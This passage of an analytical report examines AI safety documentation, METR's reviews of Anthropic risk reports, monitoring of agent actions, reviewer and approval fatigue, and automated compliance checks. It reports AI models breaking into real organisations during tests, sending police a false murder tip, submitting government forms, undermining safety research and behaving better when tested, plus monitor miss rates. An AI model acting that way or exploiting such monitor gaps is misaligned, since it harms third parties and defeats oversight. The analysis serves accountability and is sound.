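| Four checks failed | No |
| Two checks never ran | No |
| One of the 34 had been failing for five months until yesterday | Not from a passed result alone |
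| The filter that removes names from stored chats is on, but misses one name in ten | Only that the filter is on |
| The company's chatbot gives customers dangerous medical advice | No, because the probes don't read conversations |

Another company that passed 34 checks out of 34 would get the same report. A reader with a list of all 40 checks might notice that six were missing, but couldn't tell which had failed and which had never run. Presumably the company's own staff can see the failures elsewhere in the software. People outside the company, whom the report is meant to convince, would have to ask about them.

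A report of this kind on the Nimrod would have left out the "open" fire risk that later proved useful to the inquiry. The software already has the result of every check, so it could fix this by attaching a list of the checks with their dates and marking which ones failed or never ran. That would add perhaps a page and make the report far more useful.

Even a complete list would leave out the last two facts in the table, because the probes check settings, not what a system does. To find out whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice, somebody has to test it or read its conversations. Anthropic's system cards include this kind of evidence, which is one reason they are so long.

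### How much of the text does AI write?

Agile V and AI Trust OS are designed to have AI do most or all of the drafting. Agile V is a small case study and AI Trust OS is a proposed architecture, so they show what is possible but not how many companies work this way.

There is no reliable figure for how much of AI developers' published documentation is drafted by AI. It could be a few paragraphs or most of the text. The page counts don't help much, because longer cards could result from easier drafting, more safety researchers or more tests. If AI did draft much of the text in 2026, the drop from 319 pages to 212 shows that easy drafting doesn't always lead to longer documents.

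A few of the corrections hint at human writers. In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic fixed "of of", a slip that language models seldom make. In the June 2026 card, Anthropic changed "behaviour" to "behavior", which suggests that people with different spelling habits worked on it. These fixes are very weak evidence about the hundreds of other pages.

AI's role in producing the evidence in the cards is much clearer. In May 2025, Anthropic was already using automated graders to judge whether tens of thousands of answers were harmful. The September 2026 card draws on automated audits of the model's behaviour and automated interviews about its welfare, and it includes a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". An AI system can therefore help generate the test results, score them and comment on the conclusions, even if people write every sentence of the final text.

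A single percentage for AI-written text might not mean much. Suppose a researcher gives Claude her test results, Claude drafts ten pages, and she rewrites five of them after going back to the data. AI drafted all of the section and wrote about half of the final text. A colleague might write ten pages himself from an AI-generated summary of the results without opening the transcripts. By either measure, his section contains no AI writing, but he may know less about the model's behaviour than she does.

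For each important claim, developers could name the person who checked it against the underlying results and state whether AI drafted the passage. This would be more useful than publishing the percentage of text written by AI. Software could record most of this information automatically, but a person would still have to spend time checking the claims.

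## What do outside reviewers find when they check AI companies' safety reports?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports in 2026. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found some of the evidence too weak to show this. After seeing internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold for AI-accelerated research by July, although the public report suggested otherwise.

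Other reviewers had only the published documents. They found real problems too, but they could rarely check whether a reported result was correct.

### What a careful reader can find in a public document

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, analysed Anthropic's 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test any models. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card disclosed several ways in which safety had got worse, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

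The most worrying result came from the British government's AI testing institute, which found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking hidden instructions in the text it reads and at handling conversations about self-harm.

"Seven times more likely" could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 5% to 35%, so readers need the underlying rates to judge how bad the increase is. But a summary should at least direct readers to a result like this, since few people will read 319 pages to find it.

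Simula could make this criticism only because Anthropic had published the results. Simula's researchers found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They rated Anthropic as more open than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into training data, though they criticised it for no longer disclosing some details about such leaks. A company that left out the bad results would have avoided the complaint about its headline, so this kind of criticism can fall hardest on the companies that disclose the most.

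However, outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card, because some depended on Anthropic's own test software and others on large amounts of computing power or on settings that customers can't use.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave public readers more specific claims to check. The section on misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend, divides its argument into eight numbered claims. Claim 1, for example, is that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without leaving visible signs. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false, which makes it a good place for critics to start.

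In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reviewed each of the company's claims. He thought Claim 1 was probably true for now, but rejected Claim 7, that the company had considered the threats well enough. Anthropic had listed eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe and explained why each was unlikely, but in his view this was little evidence against a ninth that nobody had thought of. He also questioned Anthropic's confidence that its monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour, because the company discovered Claude's break-ins at real organisations only when it searched old transcripts.

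These are good objections, and he needed no special access to make them. But he found several other claims hard to evaluate as an outsider, because they depend on the company's experience training its models.

### A conclusion METR accepted for other reasons

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The worry is that an AI system that can do research by itself could advance a dangerous technology faster than people could control it.

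Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its employees used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because too few people had taken part, the questions were poorly framed, and the answer options were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer this kind of question accurately. When Anthropic summarised the results, it counted one missing response as negative.

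A single missing answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could do their job. Nineteen say no and one skips the question, but the company reports that all 20 said no. The person who skipped it might be the only one who had seen the model do the job.

Even 20 real "no" answers would be weak evidence. If 14% of the company's researchers thought the model could do their job, a random sample of 20 researchers would still include none of them about one time in 20.

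METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could substantially speed up research long before that, which might create some of the same danger. This was the main issue in the August report.

METR said it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it relied only on the evidence in the February report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields since its release.

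METR reached a similar verdict on a separate Anthropic report about the risk of sabotage by the same model. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but thought several steps in the argument were weak. Its main concern was that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so there might be more that nobody had found. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

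In both reviews, METR relied partly on what happened after release. That is reasonable evidence for keeping a model on sale, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding whether to release the model. For that decision, the company needed the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate.

METR published two reviews of each report, one of the original and one of a revised text. It expected Anthropic to make similar revisions to the public versions, so the reviews probably improved the documents. But better wording could not solve the whole problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

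### The August report, with and without internal data

METR reviewed two sections of the August report under very different conditions.

| | October 20 review | November 5 review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Misalignment | Automated research |
| Material | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The private version, extensive internal data and staff interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |

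*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers could judge whether the argument was coherent but had no internal data to compare it with. Anthropic did not use its right to redact, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

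The two reviews cover different subjects, so we can't attribute differences between their findings to how much access the reviewers had. A better test is to compare what the public report, the private version and METR each said about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Anthropic's public report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

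At 1.97 times the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes about six months and three days, compared with six months at exactly twice the pace. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish the two.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a factor of two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

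METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it "plausible" that these models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

The public sentence was not false, since Anthropic's central estimate was below two. But it left out the two facts a reader most needed, which were how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. METR could see both in the private version, so it needed only the full text, not the raw data, to expose the omission.

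The public report still helped because it gave METR a definite statement to compare with the private figures. METR could not have made that comparison if Anthropic had written only that AI was "increasingly useful" to its researchers. But someone who had only the public version could have reread that statement without learning that Anthropic thought it might be wrong.

### What the internal data added

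METR also made its own estimate, this time for October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

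The main measurement that METR could publish uses an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He acknowledges that, with only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single large jump and then continued at its old pace, but he says the unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

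Internal access also made METR more sceptical of some impressive figures. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, as Brinsa reports, and its estimate of how much the model sped up the company's overall progress was about a sixth as high. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

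METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation for the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it. Anthropic's own staff, however, disagreed about how much AI contributed.

None of this proves that Anthropic had passed its threshold in July. METR's estimate is for October and uses a different baseline from the policy. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later progress look faster than it was. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, went further than the review and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

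Anthropic was moving towards the same view. Shortly before METR published its findings, the company stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This was less than three months after the August statement of "not yet by a factor of 2". The models had improved in the meantime, so that statement may have been right at the time, but the change shows how quickly a risk report can go out of date.

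An outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic found the fourth break-in, which its own search had missed, after gathering transcripts to give to METR.

### What the public has to take on trust

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to say where Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

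Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, since a description of how a company sped up its research would help others do the same. But the company also has a commercial interest in keeping such details from competitors, and an outsider can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

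Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. This matters particularly because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team might have reached a different conclusion from the same data, but no other team could examine it.

The assessment was also small. Two and a half people spent eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, on a question that Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, but could refuse individual requests.

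A review can also miss a serious problem that falls outside its scope. METR's February reviews covered automated research and sabotage but not biological weapons, so they didn't address the filters missing from contractors' chats, which The Next Web considered the most serious matter in the August report.

Anthropic cooperated with all of these reviews. Mowshowitz notes that a separate trust that helps govern the company could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. METR took no payment for the acceleration assessment, but it needs the company's permission to return, which could tempt it to soften its findings. Its published criticism suggests that it didn't. Still, a company with more to hide would be less likely to invite METR in, so these results may give too favourable a picture of the industry.

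METR's conclusions came close to the kind of independent evidence that reduces harm in Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance, but Anthropic kept control of much of the material METR relied on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their October review before this announcement, so Anthropic could still have blocked it.

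OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar promise in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that what followed was more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. He hoped it would be a step towards full access.

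In the longer of the two pilots whose length is public, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods for aligning and controlling them or their successors. They will look at training, testing and the company's internal use of its models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises that Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work.

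Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Its staff can read the models' raw reasoning, transcripts of earlier tests and safety case documents. This is far more than outsiders normally see, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

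Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The second restriction could hide the most important findings. METR's estimate at Anthropic depended partly on unreleased models, and an internal model may be more capable than anything on sale. If Transluce discovered that such a model regularly deceives its testers and that OpenAI's tests don't detect this, the public would not learn about it from Transluce's report.

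OpenAI's board would still learn about it, because its Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted findings. The committee is much better placed than the public to make the company act. If it did nothing, Transluce could complain to it directly, but could tell the public only that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions.

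## Can human reviewers keep up with AI logs and drafts?

Outside reviews like METR's last for a limited time, but an organisation that runs AI agents has to check their actions every day, and nobody can read all the records. People therefore tend to read only what monitoring software flags. If the software raises many false alarms, even the flagged records are too many to read, and reviewers get less careful as review requests pile up. They can do much better with a small number of well-chosen records.

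### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose an organisation logs 1,000,000 agent actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor flags 90 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. That makes about 5,090 alerts, of which 1.8% are real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them takes 424 hours a day, which is full-time work for 53 people.

The monitor correctly classifies 99.5% of harmless actions, but its reviewers still see about 56 false alarms for every real alarm, because harmless actions are so common that a 0.5% error rate produces thousands of alerts.

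| | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Full-time reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 5,090 | 1.8% | 53 |
| Ten times as many actions, harmful ones included | 50,895 | 1.8% | 530 |
| Ten times as many log entries, still 100 harmful | 50,090 | 0.2% | 522 |
| One-tenth the false-alarm rate (0.05%) | 590 | 15% | 6 |
| Ten times as many actions and one-tenth the false-alarm rate | 5,900 | 15% | 61 |

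In the third row, the organisation needs almost 470 extra reviewers because it records more harmless detail, even though the agents do no more harm than before.

Few organisations would hire them. If the original 53 people had to handle ten times as many actions, they could spend 30 seconds on each alert or skip nine in ten. If they skipped at random, they would see about 90 of the 1,000 harmful actions.

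A lower false-alarm rate helps a lot, but it can mean missing more harmful actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a monitor that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The monitor's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, wrongly flagging 8.5% of harmless actions and missing 6.6% of real cases where the agent overstepped. A second stage examines the flagged actions more carefully. Together, the two stages wrongly flag only 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of the real cases of overstepping.

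At those rates, the organisation in the example would need about 886 reviewers if it used only the first stage and about 43 if it used both, but using both would let through about ten more harmful actions a day. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Claude Code mostly avoids needing reviewers, because the monitor blocks the action and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. A false alarm then means the agent has to retry, but it doesn't take up five minutes of someone's time. This works only if the monitor runs before the action, and it doesn't help anyone who has to search old logs. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts in its search for break-ins. At five minutes each, that work would have kept about 380 people busy for a year. Five minutes would also have been far too short for some transcripts, since the runs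 with break-ins lasted 10 to 34 hours.

### Alert fatigue

Electronic health records warn doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Paying less attention as alerts accumulate is known as alert fatigue.

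However, overriding an alert is often the right decision. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined overrides in outpatient care and judged about half of them appropriate. In the example above, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time, even though she would miss all 90 real alerts.

Anthropic has had a related problem reviewing the practice tasks it uses to train its models. Some tasks have flaws that let a model earn a reward by cheating, so software flags suspicious ones and a person decides what to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. In some cases reviewers also dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. The company doesn't say whether those reviewers were overloaded or found the tasks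 hard to judge.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. Reviewers could catch up because no new changes were coming in, but the company had to accept the delay.

### Approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code used to ask users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's earlier figures, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). "Approval fatigue" means that people keep approving requests without paying much attention to them.

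The approval rate can't show how common this is. Most commands are safe, so a user who read every one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers had refused six of the commands it let through, so adding human review to the monitor would have raised the share stopped only from 89% to 89.6%.

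The study supported a product that Anthropic was about to make the default, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete her employer's database. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Low stakes also don't easily explain why they caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

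If the 53 reviewers in the example did no better than these testers, they would recognise about 12 of the 90 real alerts. They would probably do better, because reviewing would be their whole job rather than an interruption. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume that a person who sees an alert will recognise the problem.

Many users also prevent the requests from appearing. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

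Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposes. Many who reject a plan presumably want a different design and haven't spotted a danger, but they must at least have looked at it. A developer may therefore notice a risky step more easily in one plan than in the 40th permission request of the afternoon.

### Reviewing drafts and code

Checking a draft is harder when the reader trusts whoever or whatever wrote it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested it with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

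Experience offers reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% in the least experienced group and from 82% to 46% in the most experienced. Doctors who sign notes drafted by AI scribes face a similar task. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that these doctors remain responsible for mistakes that can be hard to detect.

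Software maintainers, who decide which changes go into a shared program, also have to check work from strangers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used free data-transfer tool curl, described his team's workload in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). About 20% of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk, and only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four people typically spent at least half an hour each on a report, which adds up to at least 30 hours of work for each real vulnerability.

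AI was only part of the problem, since most of the invalid reports were not obvious AI junk. But a plausible report now takes minutes to write, and disproving one takes almost as much work as before. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports, which removed one reason to send weak ones.

AI tools also find real bugs. In autumn 2025, Stenberg's team fixed about 50 from a list that the researcher Joshua Rogers had compiled with AI-based tools. Good reports also take time to review, but fixing the bugs they describe makes the program safer.

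AI-written code adds to reviewers' work even when it is good. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted Claude Code's automatic mode, users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). If each one takes as long to review as before, their colleagues must spend about 25% more time reviewing. This was not an experiment, and the most productive developers may have been the first to switch, so the mode may have caused only some of the increase.

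### Why the false murder tip took 81 days to reach the police

On July 18, 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in a single short message. Anthropic had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic told it not to log in, buy things or submit "anything destructive", but didn't prohibit filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of a suspect.

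Three records of the tip existed almost at once:

| Record | Who held it | Who looked at it before September 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript of the test run | Anthropic | Apparently nobody |
| Entry in the website's tip records | Police | Nobody |
| Email announcing the tip | Police | Only a spam filter |

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found their two records only after Anthropic told them about the tip. Even if a detective had read the entry in July, she would have had no easy way to tell that an AI model had written it. Anthropic's transcript already contained everything needed to work out what had happened, so a more detailed log would not have shortened the delay.

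For the first five days, nobody was searching for incidents of this kind. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It began searching old transcripts on July 23. Finding the tip took another 67 days because the company started with cybersecurity tests and left "lower-risk" ones until last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

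Starting with cybersecurity was reasonable because the break-ins happened there. But the random-website test let a model act on other people's live sites, so "lower-risk" is a questionable label. Novaknown also reports that Anthropic's agents sent 19 incomplete visa applications through a US government form in August, while the search was under way. Officials processed none of them. Reviewing tests that involved web forms earlier might have prevented these submissions.

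The last nine days are harder to justify. Anthropic said it told the police "as soon as our technical review was complete", but it had shut down the test on September 28, the day it found the tip, so it already knew enough to act. It could have phoned the police that day and sent the details later. The delay made no difference in this case, but detectives could have spent those nine days following a false lead.

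Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in its October report. That result is weak evidence that the tools would catch a new kind of incident, because their designers already knew about these cases.

### Is a sample enough?

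Reviewers don't have to find every harmful action if many have the same cause. Anthropic needed only one transcript to shut down the random-website test. Similarly, an organisation that finds three of its 100 daily harmful actions may be able to prevent most of the others by fixing one instruction.

How large the sample has to be depends on how common the problem is. If a share *p* of all records contains it, the chance that a random sample of *n* records includes at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, reviewers need roughly these samples:

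| How common the problem is | Records to read | Time at five minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

In the example, one in 10,000 actions is harmful, so finding one by random reading could take as long as reviewing nearly six days of alerts. Random sampling is good for finding common faults but poor for finding rare ones.

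Choosing records by risk is far more efficient. Suppose 2% of the agents' actions involve moving money, deleting data or contacting outsiders, and these include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Running the monitor only on that 2% would produce about 172 alerts a day, which two people could review. The monitor would catch 72 harmful actions, compared with 90 if it covered every action and the organisation had 53 reviewers.

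The first round of Anthropic's search for break-ins covered only cybersecurity tests in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. These tests made up 0.03% of the transcripts in the later, wider scan but included three of the four incidents. A random sample of the same size would have had only about a one in 500 chance of including any of the seven test runs involved in the four incidents.

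Checking a sample is much less useful when a single action could be disastrous, because reviewers would probably learn of it too late. Software or a person has to stop those actions beforehand, and a person is more likely to read the requests carefully if there are only a few a day.

Choosing records by risk also fails when somebody misjudges the risk, as Anthropic did with the random-website test. Reviewers can guard against this by also reading some records they expect to be harmless. If the model had submitted a form in one of every 20 runs of that test, someone who read 50 transcripts, which would take about four hours, would have had a 92% chance of seeing at least one submission. Any form sent to a real website would have revealed the gap in the instructions, so the reviewer would not have needed to find the murder tip itself.

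## Can AI read and check the records that AI produces?

AI can read far more than any team of reviewers, and it can sometimes check whether a record is correct. It checks best when the record contains everything a checker needs, as a mathematical proof does. Most claims about the safety of an AI system depend on facts outside the document, so checking them requires a test of the system or a reliable log of what it did.

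### When reading gets faster too

Reading is no longer slow, though much of the pessimism about easily produced writing assumes it is. Claude, for example, reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for break-ins.

AI can save time overall if it speeds up reading as well as writing. In the earlier example of an office where AI cut the writing time per record to a tenth, extra reading raised the weekly total from 1,500 minutes to 1,897. If AI also cuts the reading time per record to a tenth, reading takes 158 minutes and the total falls to 474. The total drops below the original 1,500 minutes once each record takes about 25% less time to read.

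The SEC wants to shorten companies' annual reports, but the finance researcher Bradford Levy argues in Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) that AI is making this effort increasingly irrelevant. Andrew Behar, who runs a shareholder advocacy group, complains that the SEC is trying to suppress information just as investors become able to handle more of it. The SEC's chief economist, Joshua White, replies that companies also have to verify what they publish and stand behind it. Helping investors read faster does not reduce that burden.

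How much time the office saves also depends on how well the AI reads the records. Spending one minute on a summary instead of ten on the full record is useful to a supervisor only if the summary mentions the problems she would have noticed herself.

### Do summaries help people understand long reports?

Annual reports are a good test of AI summaries because they are long and investors have money at stake. In an early study, *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company documents were much shorter than the originals and explained stock-market reactions better. They withdrew the paper in October 2025 after one of them tried and failed to replicate the key results, so it should no longer count as evidence that summaries work.

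Two later experiments, both still preliminary drafts, assigned AI help at random and reached different results.

Wong, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures*, studied online meetings where Chinese companies answer investors' questions about their annual reports, which average about 200 pages. A random subset of the 1,105 companies had a link to a five-point AI summary on their meeting pages. Companies with the link received an average of 19.9 questions, compared with 14.3 for the others. Their managers also gave longer and more specific answers. People who had asked nothing the year before were more likely than returning questioners to ask about topics from the summaries.

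The summaries clearly got more people to engage with the reports, but the experiment did not test whether those people understood the companies better. Shortening one document also had a small rebound effect. It led to more questions and longer answers, which someone else may then want summarised.

The other experiment was less encouraging. Wagner (2025), in *Standardization, AI, and the processing costs of sustainability disclosures in the field*, asked accounting students and sustainability professionals to compare companies' greenhouse-gas emissions using their published reports. Participants given a chatbot that looked up relevant pages before answering were slower and less accurate than those without it, and only those without it improved with practice.

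The chatbot's errors do not fully explain this, since it gave the exact figure 80% of the time when participants asked for a company's direct emissions. Wagner suggests people had trouble trusting its answers. Today's models would probably make fewer errors, but people who distrust an answer still have to look it up.

A standard format was more useful than the chatbot. Participants who read reports written under new EU rules were 15% more accurate and took about as long, even though those reports averaged 3.7 times as many pages. A reader who knows where to find a figure can skip most of the other pages.

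Many professional investors already use AI to read what companies disclose. In a May 2026 survey of 100 institutional investors, 16% used it all the time to analyse transcripts of earnings calls and another 45% used it less often (*How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures*, 2026). Private investors, by contrast, seldom ask AI to summarise company filings, according to CUHK Business School. Ko, Gao and Leung (2026) concluded in *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?* that AI summaries of earnings calls do not necessarily narrow the gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors, even when analysts use them and work faster.

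### Checking the system behind the document

A summary of a false document will usually be false too. Software can avoid this problem by testing the system that the document describes.

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turned parts of the EU's AI Act into 43 automated pass-or-fail checks and tested them on two AI systems that companies were already using, a chatbot for regulated advice and a generator of marketing text. A team of lawyers and engineers also audited both systems by hand for comparison.

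A written description was not enough to catch one of the chatbot's problems. The company rebuilt the chatbot's collection of reference documents every week. Over six weeks, the share of questions on which the chatbot made things up rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, but nobody reassessed the system or updated its fact sheet. The automated check caught the first rebuild because it compares a digital fingerprint of the document collection with the one from the last assessment.

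The software found all eight problems that the auditors had found in the chatbot and all four in the text generator. The chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72, but people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures the software had flagged. Even if the automated part took no time, the time saved could not exceed 81% unless the human review also got faster.

Cutting the time per audit by 75% need not cut the yearly total by 75%, because faster audits may also become more frequent. The company had audited the chatbot by hand every quarter, which took 288 hours a year at 72 hours per audit. At 18 hours per audit, auditing after every weekly rebuild would take 936 hours a year. However, later audits would probably find fewer failures to review, and catching a problem within a week may be worth some extra work.

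Finding 12 out of 12 problems is a good result from a small sample. Even if the 12 were typical of all such problems, the true detection rate could be as low as 78%. The comparison also leaves out any problems that both the auditors and the software missed, and it doesn't measure how many false alarms the software raised.

Another difficulty is that the law often gives no number to check. The AI Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness, for example, but software needs a passing score. Paul and Nandy calculate it as follows:

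passing score = the higher of (minimum for the field) and (provider's claimed score − tolerated drop)

Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot resists 97% of attacks, the tolerated drop is three points and the minimum for the field is 85%. The chatbot then needs 94% to pass. If the provider had claimed only 90%, it would need 87%. A cautious provider could make the test easier by claiming less, until the required score fell to the 85% minimum. Paul and Nandy's software records these choices so that an assessor can dispute them. Paul and Nandy also warn that a pass covers only the criteria someone has written into the checks.

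### Scoring documents for completeness

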